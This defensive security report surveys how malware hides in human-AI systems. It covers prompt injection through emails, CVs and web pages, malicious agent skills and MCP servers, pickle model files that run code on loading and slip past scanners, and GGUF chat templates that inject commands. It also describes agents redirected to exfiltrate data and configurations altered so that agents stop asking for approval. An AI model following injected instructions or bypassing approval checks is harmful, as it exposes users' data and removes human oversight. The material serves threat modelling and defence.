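# Malware hidden in systems that combine AI with people: threat models, known cases and defences

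## What a human-AI system is and where malicious code can hide in it

Malware is code or instructions that someone places in a computer system to act against the system's owner or user. A human-AI system has an outcome that depends on both an AI component and a person who uses, supervises, approves or carries it. Malware can enter such a system by all the routes it can take into other software. It can also enter by some new routes, because an AI component can act on plain text and people tend to act on what the AI shows them.

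### Four ways to combine a person with an AI

The person can stand in several positions, and the position decides when anyone has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

- A person uses an assistant. An office worker pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks for a summary. If the summary is false, the worker finds out only by reading the contract.
- A person approves an agent's actions. A programmer's coding tool proposes to install a software package and waits for a yes.
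- A person decides on the strength of an AI's report. A doctor reads a scan on which a diagnostic model has marked a suspicious area.
- A person carries a device that contains a model. A hearing aid uses a small model to separate speech from background noise, and the wearer hears only the result. A brain implant that decodes nerve signals belongs here as well.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, describes human-AI configurations ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual. In these configurations, an AI system may decide alone, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision maker an additional opinion. The doctor with the marked scan gets an additional opinion, and the programmer's tool defers to the programmer, at least formally. The carried device fits the scheme badly because its wearer neither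 judges its output nor hands it the decision. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (Prakash and Mathewson, 2020) summarises a closer description from 2017 work by Pilarski and colleagues, in which the person and the prosthesis are two agents inside one information-processing system.

A product can also move between arrangements. Once a programmer turns off the approval prompts, nobody is approving anything, whatever the product's documentation describes.

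### "Hybrid" has no fixed meaning

Vendors and researchers often call such combinations "hybrid systems", but "hybrid" does not always mean that a person is involved. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026), for example, uses "hybrid AI" to mean a neural network combined with a system of explicit logical rules.

Researchers who write about "hybrid intelligence" agree that a person is essential but disagree about how much the person has to do. Prakash and Mathewson count every system that draws on both human and machine intelligence at any point in its life cycle. They include a classifier of cat photographs, because people collected the data and debugged the model, and conclude that practically all AI systems are hybrids. They contrast this with a narrower definition from Dellermann and colleagues (2019), who require that human and machine achieve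 more together than apart and that both keep learning from each other. The narrower definition excludes a tool for training a small classifier by example, because the user learns nothing from the training. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey, gives the Dellermann definition and another that emphasises extending people's abilities instead of replacing them.

Neither extreme is much use for security, because the broad definition covers nearly everything and the narrow one would exclude a doctor whose diagnostic model never learns from her. In this report, a human-AI system is one where, in operation, a person relies on an AI component and what happens next depends on both. A buyer who sees "hybrid AI" in a product's documents still has to ask whether a person checks anything.

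### Malware, delivery and payload

NIST's glossary collects definitions of malware and malicious code from many US government publications. Most describe a program, or more broadly software or firmware (the software built into a device), that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data, meaning that it exposes them, alters them or makes them unusable. One entry also includes hardware. None plainly covers a sentence in an email, though a sentence can be enough to cause the same harm when the system includes a language model. The definition at the start therefore includes "code or instructions".

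The definition also requires intent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates three classes of risk from the models inside agents: hostile data that reaches a model during training or use, backdoors planted in a model, and uncompromised models that do damage anyway, for example by pursuing an objective that nobody intended. The third can do just as much harm, but a search for malware will find nothing because no attacker has placed anything in the system.

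An attacker usually needs both a payload and a way to deliver it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, defines the payload as the part of a malware program that performs the malicious action. Delivery is whatever carries the payload to its target or starts it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the ASD issued jointly with partner agencies abroad, gives the example of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The email is the delivery, and it need not contain a program that a virus scanner could find. The payload is the file that the agent downloads. It could be an ordinary infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, keys and login sessions, and which criminals also spread through fake installers.

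### Model files, agents and add-ons

An AI model can be treated as a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus a description of how to combine them. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model does. A model file stores the weights on disk, and software called a loader reads the file into memory.

Some formats let a file of numbers run code when it is loaded. The best-known is pickle, a general format for saving data in the programming language Python. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a 2026 classification of AI threats by the security software vendor Sophos, records that attackers have already used pickle files to deliver "traditional" backdoors.

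In ordinary security work, a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer. A backdoor in a model is behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark on an image. A "backdoored model" in the news may therefore be a file with normal weights that opens the computer to an outsider as it loads, or a file that runs no malicious code as it loads but whose weights misbehave when triggered. A scan for code could catch the first but not the second. Weights can also conceal a payload, as a picture can conceal a message. This is called stegomalware, and the hidden bytes stay harmless until another program extracts and runs them.

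An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files or send messages. NIST defines an agent system as at least one generative model together with "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to use a tool, the scaffolding carries out the request, either immediately or after an approval step, in which a person must consent to the action.

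Skills are one of the two most important kinds of add-on for agents. A skill is usually a text file of instructions, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) presented the format, and the company made it an open standard in December 2025. According to the Agent Skills documentation, an agent loads the name and description of every available skill when it starts, so even a skill that nobody uses puts a little text in front of the model. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions, follows them, and runs the bundled scripts if it needs to. Someone who vets a skill by opening only its scripts therefore misses the instructions, which the agent reads whenever it uses the skill.

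An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside data and services. The protocol's specification classes tools as arbitrary code execution, meaning that a tool can in principle run any code. It advises applications to treat a tool's description of itself as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and it requires the user's explicit consent before an application invokes any tool. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so whether a user ever sees a request for consent depends on whoever built the application.

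### Why plain text can do the work of code

Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from the data they work on, and one family of attacks works by disguising instructions as data. The standard example is SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and on a carelessly written website an attacker can get the database to execute a fragment of SQL by typing it into a form field. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part is the command, so that the database engine never interprets the rest as one.

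*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such cure. His example is a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score each candidate's CV. The system joins the instruction and the CV into a single text. The model processes that text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the most likely next token. Nothing in this procedure marks some tokens as instructions and others as material to examine. If a candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve the application, the model receives it in the same text as the recruiter's request and may follow it. In a prompt injection like this one, the model follows instructions placed in the content it reads, as if its user had given them.

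Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions from the proper source, or mark where outside text begins and ends. David C accepts that such techniques make an attack harder, but objects that they all impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He infers that a complete fix may never come. This is a judgement about today's architecture, which he does not claim to have proved, but it is the safer assumption for anyone designing a system now. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with its own privileges that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf. In the worst case, the attacker could do whatever direct access to the model's tools would allow. A chatbot with no tools may give a wrong answer, while an agent that can send mail and run commands could do much more harm.

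Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, distinguish prompt injection from older injection attacks by what executes the attacker's input: the database engine in SQL injection, the operating system's shell in command injection, and the language model in prompt injection. They find two further differences. The input can be an image or a sound recording as well as text, and the same input can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so a single failed injection is weak evidence that a system is safe. They use the term "promptware" for prompt injections that behave like malware, in that they persist, spread or receive commands from outside, and they divide such an attack into seven stages. They exclude conventional exploits, such as memory corruption in an application that happens to include a model, because the model plays no part in executing them.

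### The hiding places

What executes the malicious part is also the most useful question to ask of each place where it can hide.

| Hiding place | What the attacker puts there | What executes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model file | Code inside a format that can run it on loading | The loader |
| The trained behaviour | A backdoor that waits for its trigger | The model |
| Add-ons (skills, MCP servers) | Instructions, scripts or a dishonest tool | The model follows the instructions; the agent runs the scripts and calls the tool |
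| Software dependencies | Malicious code in a package that other software needs | The agent or person that installs or runs the package |
| Content the model reads | Instructions in an email, web page, document or image | The model, and then the agent if it has tools |
| The screen or device the person relies on | A false reading, an altered result, a misleading request | The person who acts on it, or the device itself if it acts on the body |

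The evidence is uneven across the rows. Real attacks have used model files. Sophos knows of no case involving trained behaviour outside research, where academics have shown that poisoning a model's training or reference data can work. This deserves some weight because Sophos sells security products and has no obvious motive to play down a threat, but a well-made backdoor is also likely to go unnoticed.

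Supply chain attacks hide malicious code in add-ons and dependencies that the victim chooses to install. Sophos gives the examples of a coding agent that pulls in a compromised package while working and a compromised MCP server that sends blind copies of emails to an outsider. Neither kind of attack is new, but the agent shortens the time between when a bad package is published and when it runs, and removes the human who might have read the list of changes first.

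Software people are most likely to leave out the last row. *DASH* (2025), a study of teams in which analysts work with AI agents and unmanned ground vehicles, treats the vehicles, the agents and the analysts as three separate targets. An adversary can feed the vehicles false sensor data so that the system misclassifies what they see, without touching the model. The adversary can also manipulate the analysts instead. People may even run code themselves. Sophos advises suspicion of any instruction from an AI model to copy something into a terminal, the window where a computer accepts typed commands.

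One attack can pass through several rows. For example, the content of a web page might instruct a coding agent to install a dependency that contains the payload. The agent might then describe the dependency on screen as a routine update, and the user might approve the installation.

### Three things that share the name "AI malware"

This report covers malware hidden in human-AI systems. Reports on "AI malware" often cover instead malware that criminals wrote with an AI's help, or malware that calls a model while it runs, as LameHug did when it queried a hosted model for commands to use against Ukrainian government targets. In both cases AI is the attacker's tool, and the victim may not own an AI system. Conversely, malware hidden in a human-AI system may be written without AI, as when an attacker writes a malicious script by hand and slips it into a skill.

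Sophos bases its classification on this difference, separating malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of AI, because the two need different defences. Malicious code written with a chatbot's help arrives as an ordinary file, and existing detection still applies to it, although there may be much more of it. Attacks on AI systems depend largely on which components an organisation trusts. A figure such as a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents", Sophos's own illustration, is meaningless if it combines phishing emails drafted by a model with coding agents that installed a poisoned package.

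Professional sources also mix malware that uses AI with malware hidden in AI systems. *AI Malware*, from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, defines the term as malicious or offensive software that depends on generative AI for its core development or for its behaviour while running. Yet its examples include a version of Amazon's Q extension for programmers into which someone had inserted instructions to delete the user's local and cloud environments, though errors in the code kept it from running properly. That attack was hidden in an assistant, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it. The list also includes malicious versions of Nx, a popular package for programmers, which Recorded Future says used AI while stealing credentials. Nx belongs in both categories because the malware was hidden in a software dependency and used AI as it ran. A defender who classifies it only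 as an "AI-powered attack" may watch for traffic to AI services and never check which packages the coding agent installs.

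## Drawing up the threat model

The hiding places in the table above exist in human-AI systems in general. A threat model is a written account of how someone could attack one particular system, how much damage each attack would do, and where someone might be able to stop it.

### Six steps

1. List the components and who supplies each. Add-ons, downloaded models and packages that an agent installs on its own belong on the list, even though nobody signed a contract for them. The supplier is whoever can change the component, which may be a stranger with an account on a public registry.
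2. Write down what each component can reach. A coding agent can usually reach files and keys, and a bookkeeping assistant may reach money. A diagnostic model reaches patients, because a doctor acts on its report.
3. Name the adversaries. Most systems should consider at least a criminal who publishes a malicious component, an attacker who has taken over an honest supplier's account, an insider, and a state.
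4. Trace each path from entry to harm, and note what executes the malicious part.
5. Mark where on the path a person could stop the attack, and describe what that person would see at that moment. "The user approves the command" is too vague. The entry should say, for instance, that the user sees a one-line summary which the agent wrote.
6. Rank the paths and record the reasons, so that a colleague can dispute them later.

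*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through most of these steps for an agent, using a method adapted from NIST's general guide to risk assessment. The system's owner first rates how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset, and the analyst then works back from the worst outcomes to the ways of causing them. The method also excludes any adversary who lacks a credible motive or a way in. A small firm can often rule out state attackers for this reason, though probably not if it writes software for a ministry.

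To estimate how likely an attack is, they split it into objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve, and list the possible routes to each. An objective is as likely as its easiest route, because the attacker will choose that one. The whole attack is only as likely as its hardest objective, because it fails if any objective fails. If $L(r)$ is the likelihood of route $r$, then

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \min_{\text{objectives}} \; \max_{r \,\in\, \text{objective}} L(r)$$

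The analyst then combines this likelihood with the impact rating to get the risk.

Their worked case is a solo developer who uses OpenClaw to handle customer-support email. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, handle files, browse the web, send messages and remember information between sessions. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to look up other customers' records and pass them on. The attacker has to redirect the agent and then get the data out. Both steps are easy in the default setup, and they rate the risk Very High (9).

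Van hamme and colleagues then run the agent's commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) with no network access. The risk score does not change, because the agent can still email the data or put it into the address of an image that the chat application fetches automatically. The risk falls to Moderate (3) only when they also restrict whom the agent may email and remove such image addresses from its replies. An attacker can still redirect the agent as easily as before, because the agent has to read customers' email.

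These scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale. Van hamme and colleagues also concede that their formula may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. As an invented example, suppose that each of ten add-ons independently has a 2% chance of turning malicious in a given year. The easiest-route rule gives the whole group a rating of 2%, but the chance that at least one turns malicious is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Van hamme and colleagues partly address this by considering the total number of usable routes as well as the easiest one.

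Threat modelling also identifies possible accidents. In another scenario, no attacker is involved, but the agent gets a database command wrong during a routine request and corrupts customers' bookings. Such accidents belong in the threat model even though they aren't malware, because the same control can help against both. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers the risk of this accident from High (6) to Moderate (3).

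### Finding paths with MITRE ATLAS

Analysts use catalogues of known attacks to find attack paths they might otherwise miss. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in, running code, keeping access or taking data out. Its techniques are ways of achieving those aims. An analyst can go through the tactics in order and ask which techniques the system's components would allow.

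Since September 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence for its techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grades mean the following:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked on a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or in an exercise where a friendly team plays the attacker.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

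The grades don't measure how often a technique is used. One incident is enough for "realized", and a technique that is hard to detect may stay at "demonstrated" only because nobody has caught anyone using it.

"Embed malware" is the ATLAS technique of putting malicious code into a model file. MITRE's *Embed Malware* warns that such a model may still work as expected, so good answers don't show that its file is clean. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* lists the technique as one way of tampering with a model, along with changing its weights or architecture. The evidence for embedded malware is stronger than the evidence for poisoned weights. *Embed Malware* on PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, grades the technique "realized" and cites malicious models that the security firm ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. PromptRiskDB grades poisoned weights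 only "demonstrated", which fits Sophos's statement that it knows of no case of a backdoored model outside research.

Three of MITRE's ATLAS entries for agent tools have similar names but describe different attacks. In *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, an attacker alters a harmless tool that is already in an agent's environment, for example by changing its description or redirecting its output. The attacker wants persistence, meaning a lasting hold on the agent. A tool that is malicious when it first appears on a registry falls under "publish poisoned AI agent tool". In *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, the attacker leaves the tool alone and places malicious content where the tool will fetch it. The distinction matters to defenders because vetting a tool before installation can catch one that is already malicious but not one that is altered later.

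ATLAS has limits as a source of paths. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which promotes Cisco's own framework, criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and for not prescribing controls. ATLAS does list possible mitigations, but the first criticism is fair for any catalogue that depends on reported cases. Some entries also come from companies with products to sell. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, says its researchers shaped several of the agent techniques added in early 2026, including tool data poisoning. Such commercial interests may influence which attacks get an entry first, though they don't make the entries wrong.

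### The OpenClaw investigation

In a report dated 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) applied ATLAS to four OpenClaw cases from the preceding weeks:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. Through them it was possible to read stored credentials and, by chatting with the agent, to gain full control of the container it ran in.
- Researchers published a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on the public skill registry, as a proof of concept.
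- A researcher showed that one click on a crafted link could lead to a takeover of the user's computer.
- The security firm HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, which would then take new commands from a remote server.

All four cases were the work of researchers, so on their own they support no grade above "demonstrated". But attackers have used some of the same techniques elsewhere, including compromising third-party skills and stealing data through an agent's tools, so MITRE marks those as "realized". MITRE also reports seven new techniques.

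The most useful result for a threat model is the overlap between the cases. MITRE found that prompt injection, the agent's use of its tools and changes to the agent's configuration kept recurring. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls such steps chokepoints. If four attack paths on a team's list pass through the agent's configuration file, protecting that file is probably more useful than adding a separate defence at each entry point.

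### OWASP, NIST and the missing person

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list is shorter than ATLAS and easier to use in a first meeting. It also includes attacks on the person, under the heading "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes operators who were misled by confident, polished explanations into approving harmful actions. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the same entry as exploiting people's over-trust to manipulate them or extract sensitive data.

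Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example incident for only six of the ten risks, though they insist that none is theoretical. The risk discussed here is one of the four without an example. The list also covers only agents, so it is of little use to a doctor reading a marked scan or a person with an implant.

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is the most systematic of the three. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. It covers predictive models as well as generative ones, which makes it a better starting point for the diagnostic model. None of the five criteria concerns the person who reads the output, so an attack on a scan-reading model gets the same classification whether a radiologist checks every result or nobody does.

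ATLAS falls between the two. MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* describes a victim who invokes a malicious tool while using an agent, so the definition includes the person as the one who triggers the attack. It does not cover what the person saw or why it looked safe.

The one attempt to score such frameworks against each other, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), rated 16 of them against 193 threats and put OWASP's agentic work first, at 65.3% coverage. According to the paper, no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat, so 65.3% can't mean that OWASP deals with two thirds of the threats. An AI model generated the original list of threats, and one certified professional did the first expert review. This evidence is too weak to base the choice of framework on. A reasonable compromise is to trace paths with ATLAS, use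 the OWASP list to check for omissions, and do step 5 by hand.

### A six-person team

An invented team of six programmers sells invoicing software. Their coding agent can run commands on their laptops, read their shared support mailbox and send email from it. They have installed ten skills from a public registry and downloaded one open model from a public repository. One programmer runs the model on a laptop to sort customers' messages by urgency.

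The system may have more suppliers than the team expects. The agent's vendor supplies both the agent and the model behind it. The ten skills may each have a different publisher. The open model comes from whoever uploaded that copy, who may not be the laboratory that trained it. A mail provider runs the mailbox, but anyone who knows the address can send messages to it.

The agent has the rights of the programmer who started it, so it can reach the source code, cloud keys and saved logins on the laptop. Anyone who can read the mailbox may also be able to take over accounts registered to that address, because many services send password-reset links by email. The open model affects only the order of the support queue, but the program that loads it has all the programmer's rights.

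The team keeps criminal publishers and compromised suppliers on its list of adversaries. It also keeps insiders, although any of the six people who already hold the keys would have little need to hide malware in an AI component. It removes states because none of its customers would interest one. It has to add any outsider who can send it an email, an adversary the usual list omits.

| Rank | Entry | Executor | Reach | Human checkpoint, and what the person sees | Evidence grade |
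|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions in an email to the shared mailbox | The agent's model, then the agent | Mail, customer data, keys, anything a command can touch | Approval of a command, if prompts are on: the command or the agent's summary, without the email that caused it | Demonstrated |
| 2 | An update to an installed skill | The agent's model and the agent | Source code, keys, mail | None if updates are automatic; otherwise a new version number | Realized |
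| 3 | A new skill that is malicious from the start | The agent's model and the agent | Source code, keys, mail | Installation: a description, a publisher's name, a download count | Realized |
| 4 | Code in the open model's file | The loader | Files and keys on one laptop | Download: the repository page and perhaps a scan result | Realized |
| 5 | Behaviour trained into the open model | The open model | The order of the support queue | Reading the queue: a plausible but wrong urgency label | Demonstrated |

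Each grade is ATLAS's grade for the closest technique. The email grade comes from MITRE's February table, and the grade for updates is based on a case that involved an MCP server rather than a skill.

The email path comes first here because any outsider can try it, as often as they like, without anyone on the team installing anything. The agent has to read the mail to do its job, and no known defence reliably stops a model from following instructions in what it reads. Sorting by evidence grade would put the email path below three others, and a team that gave more weight to recorded incidents could reasonably put the skills first. The email path would probably drop to fourth if the team changed the system so that the agent could neither run commands nor write to new addresses while handling mail.

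Malicious updates rank second because any of the team's ten skills could receive one, possibly without anyone reviewing it. A new malicious skill would do the same damage, and attackers have published many, as in the ClawHavoc campaign on OpenClaw's marketplace. New skills rank lower because someone on the team has to decide to install them and could refuse. If the team tried out new skills every week, new skills should rank above updates.

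The model file could expose everything on one laptop, and attackers have used this route. It ranks fourth because the team can check this single file before loading it and then keep it unchanged. Trained behaviour ranks last because a mis-sorted message delays a reply. It would rank much higher if the team started passing the open model's output to the agent as instructions.

### How the exercise fails

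A common mistake is to list the person only as a safeguard, not also as a target. MITRE's OpenClaw table lists a human in the loop as a mitigation against the collection, theft and destruction of data, but has no row for attempts to deceive that human. In the one-click case from the same report, the attacker could bypass the person by changing the agent's configuration so that it stopped asking for confirmation. MITRE lists the mitigation for this technique as still under investigation.

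The OpenClaw project's own draft threat model, *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), lists approval prompts as the current defence against manipulated tool calls and rates the remaining risk as high because the defence "relies on user judgment". But it covers social engineering, the manipulation of people, only as a way to steal a pairing code or take over a skill author's account, and has no entry for an attacker who manipulates the person answering the prompt.

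The team can correct for this by asking, at every checkpoint in the table, who controls what the person sees. On the email path, the programmer may be reading a summary written by an agent that is already following the attacker's instructions. Even an honest summary can mislead. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a button marked "Update customer record" that stands for direct changes to a production database. The download count on the new-skill path can also be unreliable. In MITRE's poisoned-skill case, the researchers exploited weaknesses in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. Checkpoints also weaken with use, because people who face constant requests begin to approve them without reading them. The team should add at least one path on which the person carries out the action, such as one where an agent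 persuades a programmer to paste a command into a terminal.

The other common failure is to review a component once and assume it stays the same. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* records a case from September 2025 involving the business email service Postmark. An attacker registered the package name postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry, and at first published legitimate versions of the MCP server. Once the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a version that blind-copied every outgoing email to the attacker's address. Anyone who read the code carefully when adopting an early version would have found nothing wrong. Step 1 might have helped, because the publisher was not Postmark.

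Five months later, OpenClaw's draft still rated a poisoned skill update as unlikely and placed it in the lowest priority group, although the same draft warns that automatic updates may pull in malicious versions. The rating may partly reflect a marketplace's point of view. A marketplace receives many malicious uploads for every popular skill that passes to a new owner, while a team that has already chosen its ten skills is exposed mainly to what happens to those ten.

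Each row of the table therefore needs a version number, a publisher and a date. The team should reopen a row when the component updates or gains new access, or when someone turns off a prompt. The catalogue behind the table also changes. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry partners helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. A path the team graded "demonstrated" in February may be "realized" by the summer.

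## Checking a downloaded model file before loading it

The invented six-person team runs an open model on a laptop, and the model comes as a single file. The checks they need to do before loading it depend mostly on the file's format.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle, the general Python format mentioned earlier, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, which the loader carries out in order. Most of these instructions are simple, such as putting a number in memory or adding it to a list. Some objects are too complicated to rebuild this way, so an instruction can also name a Python function and make the loader call it.

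A pickle file can name a function for the loader to call, and whoever wrote the file chooses that function. It normally builds an array of weights, but an attacker can name one that runs a command on the computer instead. The loader will call it in the same way, with all the permissions of the person who opened the file. Nobody can patch this without breaking the format, because pickle rebuilds complicated objects by calling functions.

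Pickle is a serious problem because many people store models in it. PyTorch, one of the most popular Python libraries for training models, uses pickle by default, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports over 200,000 public PyTorch models on Hugging Face. JFrog sells model scanning, but the danger isn't in dispute, and Hugging Face's own documentation warns of it.

### The nullifAI models

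In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files held malicious code, and named the technique nullifAI. The firm had reported both models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Some posts from 2026 wrongly describe the case as a new campaign.

Each file contained a reverse shell, a small program that connects from the victim's computer to an address the attacker controls and runs the commands it receives. Hugging Face checks uploads with Picklescan, an open-source tool that scans a pickle file for calls to dangerous functions without loading it, but the tool flagged neither model.

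ReversingLabs gives two reasons why Picklescan missed the malicious files. The attacker had compressed the files with an unusual method, which probably kept Picklescan from reading them. The files also contained an error shortly after the malicious part. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it, but the loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code would run before the loader reached the error.

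To test the second reason, the researchers built a harmless pickle file that writes a line of text to disk when loaded. Picklescan warned about the intact file. After they damaged the file near its end, Picklescan reported an error but no danger. Python also failed to finish loading the damaged file, but only after writing the text to disk. An error while loading an untrusted pickle file is therefore a reason to suspect an infection, though many users would assume the download was corrupt and try again.

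Hugging Face then changed Picklescan so that it also detects threats in broken files. It's unclear whether the two models ever hurt anyone. They didn't imitate a popular model, and the unusual compression also kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. ReversingLabs thinks they look like a trial of a new method. If MITRE based its "realized" grade for embedded malware on these two models, it used something close to an experiment, though later cases on Hugging Face would justify the grade anyway.

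### Why a blocklist is never complete

Picklescan uses a blocklist of functions that a model file has no good reason to call. The list is safe only if it includes every function that could lead to running code, because an attacker needs just one that is missing. A pickle file can call functions from Python's large standard library and from any other installed package, and people who work with models usually install many.

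*Free Hugs*, by Checkmarx, which sells code-scanning tools, describes a function in Python's standard library that could run code and was missing from Picklescan's list. Picklescan's maintainer promptly added it, but Checkmarx's researchers then found another, as well as one outside the standard library, so even a complete list of standard library functions would not have been enough. ModelScan, another open-source scanner, had the same gap and copied the fix. Running a second scanner adds little if both use nearly the same list.

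Even if its list is sound, a scanner can fail if it doesn't interpret the file exactly as the loader will, because attackers can hide malware in any difference between the two. Two of the three Picklescan flaws that JFrog published on 2 December 2025 were of this kind. Picklescan misread certain files or stopped scanning them, but PyTorch still loaded them. The third was a gap in name matching that made Picklescan rate a dangerous call as only "suspicious".

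JFrog rates all three flaws 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It reported them on 29 June 2025, and the maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, three months before most people read about them. The official record for the third flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025), dates from 17 September and lists every version up to 0.0.30 as affected. JFrog filed that record and sells a competing product, but the maintainer's fix is good evidence that the flaws were real. Anyone who runs Picklescan privately should check that they have version 0.0.31 or later.

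Checkmarx and JFrog disagree about what should replace a weak blocklist. Checkmarx argues that only an allowlist, which rejects every function that nobody has approved, is sound security. JFrog objects that strict allowlists slow developers down until they turn them off, and prefers a blocklist that a research team keeps up to date, which is also what JFrog sells. Checkmarx has the better argument in principle, but it concedes that a workable allowlist for pickle models would be very hard to build. Both companies recommend avoiding the pickle format, and a team that does so doesn't need to choose between the two approaches.

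The usual alternative is safetensors, a format that stores arrays of numbers and has no way to make the loader call a function.

### What attackers put on Hugging Face in 2026

In the confirmed cases from 2026, the attackers mostly left the weights alone and used the things that come with them.

In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description page almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it included a loader script that fetched an infostealer onto Windows computers. A scan of the weights would have found nothing, because the malicious code was in the script, which the victim ran by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but adds HiddenLayer's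 judgement that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated". Nobody has published a count of real victims.

A second case, from 24 November, used a configuration file. Some models need their own code, and their configuration can direct the loading software to Python files in the same repository. The software runs these files only if the user enables the trust_remote_code setting. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's account of a fake Llama model that used this method to run malicious code before the software read any weights. An AI agent had built the repository, and fourteen seconds after the upload the code ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's keys. A later model from the same account had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 repositories the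 same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The third case comes closest to malware inside a model. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. Two of them, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows trojan at the end of the file, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that far, so the models worked normally.

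The attacker then changed the chat template, a small script inside the GGUF file that formats each conversation into the text the model reads. The new template made the model begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. According to the Russian-language report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), chatting with the model doesn't infect anything by itself, because the user still has to run the command. The other three models contained no trojan. Their templates targeted agents that can run commands, which is a form of prompt injection.

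The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of them to the two Mir2k models and 482 to the other three. It also reports that the template changed only on 26 November, one day before Düzgün published, so most of the 1,946 copies probably contain the trojan without the command that starts it. Nobody knows how many people ran the command, but it must be far fewer than 2,428. By 29 November, the download count had reached 2,807 and Hugging Face had removed all five models, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for a Hong Kong news site.

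One researcher ran the scan with his own tool, and nobody seems to have repeated it, although the removals support the five findings. Five repositories in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but all five are GGUF models, so the figure doesn't show how many pickle files are malicious. Much larger counts may not be counts of models. For example, the 3,501 Hugging Face pages in TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* advertised cheats for the game Roblox.

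### Hiding a payload in the weights

The Mir2k trojan was easy to find for anyone who looked past the end of the weights, but stegomalware hides its payload in the weights themselves. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) traces the idea to StegoNet, a set of methods by Liu and colleagues. The simplest method works because a weight is a number with more digits than the model needs. An attacker can overwrite the last few digits of many weights with pieces of a program and hardly change the model's answers.

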